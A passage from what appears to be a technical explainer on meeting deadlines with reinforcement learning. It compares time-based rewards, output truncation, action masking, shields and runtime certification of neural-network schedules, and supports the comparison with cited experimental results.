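The bonus encourages the model to use its time, but levels off towards the deadline. A correct answer after 90 per cent of the time gets 98.8 per cent of the bonus, so using the last tenth adds very little and risks the whole reward. During training, the researchers multiplied the model's generation time by different factors to prepare it for faster and slower computers.

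They then tested models with three quarters of the time that each normally needed. Accuracy counts only answers on time.

| Model | AIME on time | AIME accuracy | MATH on time | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 26.7% | 48.0% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| TimelyLM-8B, trained with the time limit | 53.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% | 52.0% |

On AIME, the trained model finished on time far more often than Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, but many of the additional on-time answers were wrong. The trained model still missed the deadline on nearly half the questions in both tests. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, finished on time less often on AIME but was equally accurate, because all of its on-time answers were correct.

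### Cutting the output off

Unlike these rewards, truncation guarantees that the output never exceeds its token limit. But it may stop the model partway through its reasoning, leaving no answer.

Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with S1, which controls length from outside the model by stopping the reasoning when the budget runs out, or adding the word "Wait" to prolong it if the model finishes early. L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1 with budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. They attribute this partly to S1 cutting off the reasoning midway, while L1 had learned to fit its reasoning within the budget.

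Truncation during training can also hurt performance. In the comparison by Lamb and colleagues, agents did better when the program let a late run continue and then gave it a reward of 0 than when it stopped the run at the budget. Neither method rewards a late success, but letting the run continue allows the agent to learn from what it did after the limit, though this takes more computation.

A cut-off in seconds has the same weakness. *JevSpawn* (2026) tests a language-model agent on puzzle games, including the number game 2048, with and without a 300-second deadline. With no deadline, raising the maximum number of rounds from 36 to 108 increased the average score on 2048 from 315 to 1,102. With the deadline and a maximum of 108 rounds, 85 per cent of the games timed out and earned nothing, and the average score was 125. The limit on rounds didn't keep the agent within 300 seconds, since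 92 per cent of the games with no deadline took longer.

A developer can instead train a model to have an answer ready whenever it is cut off. The survey describes one such system, AnytimeReasoner, which stops the reasoning at various token budgets during training and rewards the model for the answer it can give at that point. AnytimeReasoner trains the step that turns partial reasoning into an answer separately from the reasoning.

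## What can hold a hard deadline when a penalty cannot?

A program that cuts off a language model's output enforces a token limit regardless of what the model has learned, though it may leave the answer unfinished. If the work has to be complete by the deadline D, stopping the agent at D is too late. A program outside the agent has to block any earlier choice that would make the deadline impossible to meet.

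When Blanco and colleagues ran their trained scheduler for neural-network computations without any outside check, relying only on its penalty of 30 for each missed hard deadline, it met 99.8 per cent of the hard deadlines. They point out that this is still not a guarantee. At that rate, a system with ten hard deadlines a second would miss one about every 50 seconds.

### Removing actions from the agent's options

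The simplest outside check is *action masking*, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A policy network usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. To mask an action, the program replaces its score with a very large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. If four actions have equal scores, masking one raises the probability of each of the other three from 25 per cent to about 33 per cent.

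In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) compared masking with penalties in a simple strategy game. The agent directs units that collect resources on a square map, and many possible orders are invalid, such as an order to a square with no unit on it. A random choice of unit is valid 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4 × 4 map and about 0.3 per cent of the time on a 24 × 24 map. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid order, and trained four agents in each setting. A score of 40 counts as solving the task.

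| Map | Best of the four penalties | Penalty of 1 | Masking | Mask in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 40.00 | 17.37 |

On the smallest map, the agents with a penalty of 1 chose no invalid units, but they collected nothing. On the larger maps, every penalty failed because the agents rarely found a valid order that earned a reward. The penalized agents might have done better with more than 500,000 training steps, but masking solved the task on every map within 100,000.

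The last column gives the results after the researchers removed the mask from the trained agents. On the largest map, the agents chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which applies masking to workshops with random arrivals and machine failures, explains why. Training adjusts the scores of permitted actions but leaves a masked action's score alone, so a permitted action that does badly loses more probability than a forbidden one. The agent never learns to avoid forbidden actions, so the designer has to keep the mask in place after training.

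### Looking ahead with a shield

Whether an action will cause a missed deadline depends on future events, so a simple mask can't rule the action out. A *shield* works through the possible events in advance.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, while between 0 and 1 flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. If the agent opened the valve at 95 litres, up to 6 litres could enter before it could close the valve again, and the tank could overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. This keeps the agent inside the viability kernel, described earlier in the discussion of penalties on failure.

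To build a shield, the designer supplies a rough model of what the environment can do, without probabilities. A program then treats the task as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst outcome the model permits. It finds every state from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the opponent does, and the shield allows only actions certain to lead to another such state. The game for the water tank has 602 states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks no more than it must, given the model.

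For a deadline, the opponent would make every job take as long as it can. Suppose a machine that cannot interrupt its work has a job with a hard deadline in eight hours, and that job may take up to five. The shield lets the agent run a two-hour job first but blocks a four-hour one, even if the job with the hard deadline nearly always takes three hours and both jobs would nearly always finish on time.

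A shield can mask unsafe actions, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace an unsafe action with a safe one. If the shield replaces an action, the designer can either penalise the agent's original choice or give that choice the reward the replacement earned. Neither option guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay active after training.

Some shields allow actions with a small chance of disaster, so they enforce something closer to a chance constraint than a hard limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that builds the model automatically from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. In one test, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and the researchers compare shields with different thresholds against training without a shield. In the other test, the agent has to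 avoid an opponent. The researchers conclude that a worst-case shield left the agent free to learn its task, since it did not have to learn by trial and error how to avoid being caught.

### Hard and soft tasks on one processor

In *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) tested shields on deadlines. A single processor runs hard and soft tasks, and each late soft task incurs a penalty. The scheduler is given the deadlines and the possible running times, but has to learn how likely each running time is.

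In their smallest example, a hard task and a soft task both arrive every three ticks of the processor's clock, and both are due two ticks later. The hard task needs one tick. The soft task needs one tick 40 per cent of the time and two ticks otherwise, and incurs a penalty of 10 if it is late. The processor can safely run the soft task for one tick, but must then switch to the hard one. Under this policy, the soft task is late 60 per cent of the time, and the penalty averages 2 per tick. Never running the soft task is equally safe, but raises the average to 3.33. A shield permits both policies, so the agent has to learn which has the lower average penalty.

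The researchers trained agents by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Some agents had only a very high penalty for missing a hard deadline. Others had a shield that allowed every safe choice, or a simpler shield that ran hard tasks in order of deadline, earliest first, and ran soft tasks only when no hard task was waiting. The table gives the average cost of late soft tasks in six of the eight systems that included hard tasks.

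| Tasks | High penalty only | Shield with every safe choice | Earliest-deadline-first shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hard, 2 soft, regular arrivals | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 hard, 2 soft | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1 hard, 3 soft | Missed a hard deadline | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 hard, 1 soft | Missed a hard deadline | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 2 hard, 5 soft | Missed a hard deadline | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 hard, 12 soft | Missed a hard deadline | 2.68 | 2.87 |

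With the penalty alone, the agents missed hard deadlines in six of the eight systems. In the other two, they served the soft tasks less well than the shielded agents did. Each agent trained for only 10,000 steps, but Busatto-Gaston and colleagues state that long training with very high penalties did not make the agents safe either.

The earliest-deadline-first shield usually performed slightly worse because it forbids some safe choices, but it needs no calculation in advance. Finding every safe choice eventually becomes impractical because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The researchers estimated about 10³⁰ states for the largest system.

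Protecting the hard tasks can also limit what the agent learns. In another of their examples, a hard task takes the first two ticks of every four. A soft task arrives every three ticks, needs one or two, and is due after two. Only one soft job in four arrives when the processor is free for both of the ticks it might need. The scheduler doesn't see the full running time of a job that misses its deadline, so it can be sure of learning how long a soft job takes only from that one in four.

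### Checking a whole schedule before it runs

Blanco and colleagues face a harder problem. A neural network consists of many layers, some of which need the output of others, and each layer's running time depends on the processor. Checking whether the remaining hard work still fits is difficult even in much simpler cases. For example, three jobs of 6 milliseconds need 18 milliseconds of processing, and two processors provide 20 in a window of 10. But one processor would have to run two of the jobs, which takes 12. No known method decides such questions quickly in general, so the researchers compare each proposed schedule with one that they already know to be safe. This is *runtime certification*, and it works as follows:

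1. Before the system starts, a program builds a *reference schedule* that contains only the hard tasks and assumes that every computation takes its worst-case time. The tasks repeat at fixed intervals, so the schedule only has to cover one full cycle. For tasks that repeat every 10 and 15 milliseconds, that is 30 milliseconds.
2. If a user submits another hard task, the program tries to build a new reference schedule that includes it. If it can't, it refuses the task.
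3. Every 5 milliseconds, the learned policy proposes a *candidate schedule* for the next short period. This may include soft work, and it may move hard work to an earlier time or another processor.
4. The program compares the hard work in the candidate with the reference schedule.
5. If the candidate passes, the system runs it. Otherwise, the system follows the reference schedule for that period and discards the candidate's soft work.

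The comparison uses a *cut*, a time on each processor at which neither schedule has a hard computation in progress. The candidate passes if it meets four conditions:

- Up to the cut, it is a valid schedule. It runs one computation at a time on each processor, and none starts before its inputs are ready.
- Any hard job whose last computation it completes is on time.
- It completes at least the hard computations that the reference schedule completes by the cut.
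- If a computation still to come needs an earlier result, that result is ready by the time the reference schedule would start the later computation.

Suppose the reference schedule runs computation A on processor 1 from 0 to 3 milliseconds, then C from 3 to 7. Processor 2 runs B from 6 to 10, and B needs A's output. The program looks 5 milliseconds ahead. On processor 2 the cut is at 5, but on processor 1 it moves to 7, when C finishes. A candidate that puts soft work on processor 2 from 0 to 5 passes. A candidate that delays C by a millisecond fails, because C is still running at the cut. Running C first and then A completes both by 7, but A's output arrives a millisecond after B's reserved time begins, so that candidate also fails. The check never accepts an unsafe schedule, but it would reject this one even if B could start a millisecond late and still meet its deadline.

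An accepted candidate is safe because, after the cut, the system can still run every remaining hard computation at its reserved time on its reserved processor. Those times are free because the candidate has already completed everything that the reference schedule would have completed by the cut. The last condition ensures that the inputs are ready. Every job therefore finishes on time, either before the cut or at its time in the reference schedule. The same argument applies at every later check.

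This proof does not depend on how the policy chose the candidate, so the guarantee is the same for a well-trained policy, a badly trained one or a simple rule. With certification, no admitted hard job missed its deadline in any experiment. Blanco and colleagues treat this result as a test of their software, since the guarantee comes from the proof.

### What happens to the soft deadlines

Under a heavy load, with a new soft request every 10 milliseconds on average, the agent met 81.4 per cent of its soft deadlines without certification and 81.41 per cent with it. The protection therefore had almost no effect on how many it met. The best competing method met 59.50 per cent. With a request every 40 milliseconds, the gap was much smaller, at 98.29 per cent against 96.75 per cent.

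Most of the competing schedulers had no protection for hard deadlines on this kind of system, and most missed many deadlines when they ran without certification. The researchers therefore gave these schedulers the same certification program, so the comparison is between scheduling policies rather than between safe and unsafe systems. They adapted the competing methods themselves and tested everything in simulation, which may favour their own method.

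The results did not depend much on the reference schedule. Across 20 alternative schedules, the agent met between 80.39 and 81.93 per cent of soft deadlines. Changing how often the scheduler ran had a larger effect. The agent had trained to act every 5 milliseconds, and at one other interval the share fell to 69.45 per cent. The proof still guarantees the hard deadlines in such cases, so running the policy outside its training conditions harms only the soft work.

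Some of the competing methods starved individual clients, which the averages did not show. Two of them met 50.74 per cent of soft deadlines overall, but the rates for individual clients had a standard deviation of 49.99 percentage points, which is possible only if nearly every client received either almost perfect service or almost none. Under Blanco and colleagues' agent, the worst-served client had 62.05 per cent of its requests served on time, compared with 30.19 per cent under the best competing method. That client still missed its target, since every client's target was at least 70 per cent. Certification protects only hard deadlines, so it does not help clients whose soft deadlines are missed.

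### Ranking the deadline above everything else

Another approach still relies on learning to enforce the deadline but changes the objective. A *lexicographic* objective ranks goals by priority, so the agent would compare policies by lateness first and consider other rewards only to break ties. No amount of extra reward could then make up for a missed deadline.

Exact ties are rare, so *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each goal except the last a tolerance ε. The agent keeps every policy whose score on the first goal is within ε of the best, then looks for the best score on the second goal among those policies, and so on. In the ten-hour job where one job in ten takes five hours longer than planned, the first goal could be low average tardiness. With a tolerance of zero, the agent plans five hours of work. With a tolerance of 12 minutes, it plans seven, the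 same as with a ReLU penalty at κ = 25. The designer sets the 12 minutes directly, as in the Lagrangian method.

A strict ranking works badly if delays have no upper limit. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed delays, an agent with a tolerance of zero would do no work.

A learning agent also has to estimate how late each policy is, and the ranking can magnify small errors. Suppose one policy is never late, while another is late once in 10,000 jobs and earns slightly more. If the agent tries each policy on 1,000 jobs, it has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no late jobs under either. It would then treat them as tied on lateness and choose the one that is sometimes late, because it earns more. A tolerance doesn't help, because it lets the agent accept some lateness deliberately.

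For neural networks, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines a local version of the objective, which compares a policy only with others that have similar network weights. A policy can be the least late of these and still miss deadlines, even when a very different policy would always be on time.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods for lexicographic tasks had no theoretical guarantees. Many learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the next reward and the value of the following state, but this equation doesn't apply to lexicographic tasks. Some earlier methods also failed in practice, for instance by never reaching the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new algorithm, but claim only that the algorithm has the potential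 to solve these tasks.

Blanco and colleagues also describe their objective as lexicographic, with hard deadlines ranked above everything else. But they enforce that ranking through certification, so errors in the agent's estimates cannot affect the hard deadlines.

### What the guarantee depends on

Certification and shielding are only as reliable as the worst-case times behind them. Blanco and colleagues took their running times from *profiling*, which measures how long each computation takes in tests, but the longest time measured may not be the longest possible. They left some margin by including the time to write and read intermediate results, and they also allowed for scheduling time. If a computation still exceeds its limit, the proof no longer applies, and a hard job may be late even though every check has passed. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has the same weakness, since a violation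 can occur if the environment does something the model excludes. If delays have no upper limit, there is no worst-case time to enter into the schedule, and neither method can guarantee the deadline.

Guaranteeing hard deadlines also requires a schedule that meets them all. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues assume that one exists. In Blanco and colleagues' system, an admission test constructs the schedule with fast approximate methods and admits a task only after verifying the result. The test may therefore refuse a task that a more thorough search could have scheduled.

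The operator must therefore be free to refuse work. The guarantee covers only hard tasks that the system has admitted, and these repeat at intervals fixed in advance. The system can delay, reject or cancel soft requests whenever the hard tasks need the processors, though cancelling a computation loses its progress. An emergency service can't turn away urgent calls, so it would need a reliable maximum for the number of calls and enough capacity to handle them all. The guarantee can also fail if a processor breaks down, because the reference schedule assumes that every processor keeps working.

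### Why the penalty is still useful

The penalty no longer has to protect the hard deadlines, but it can still teach the agent to propose schedules that pass the check. Each rejection discards soft work. While the system follows the reference schedule, it also reserves the full worst-case time for every hard computation, even one that finishes early. With a check every 5 milliseconds, rejecting 1 per cent of candidates would mean two rejections a second.

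Blanco and colleagues report that their agent rarely needed the reference schedule. They attribute this to training with the large penalty for hard misses and an input that identifies which computations are hard. They did not test an agent without the penalty, so how much the penalty contributed is unknown.

Because certification provides the guarantee, the designer can choose κ for stable training and good service, and it need not be large enough to prevent every miss. But if the check is active during training, no hard job is ever late, so a penalty on lateness is always zero. The designer can instead train the agent in simulation without the check, where missed deadlines do no harm, or penalise rejected candidates, much as Alshiekh and colleagues suggest punishing actions that the shield replaces. A ReLU penalty would suit the second option if it measured how late the hard work in a rejected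 candidate would have been. The agent would then lose less for a candidate that is 1 millisecond late than for one that is 20 milliseconds late, so it could learn to pass the check through small improvements.
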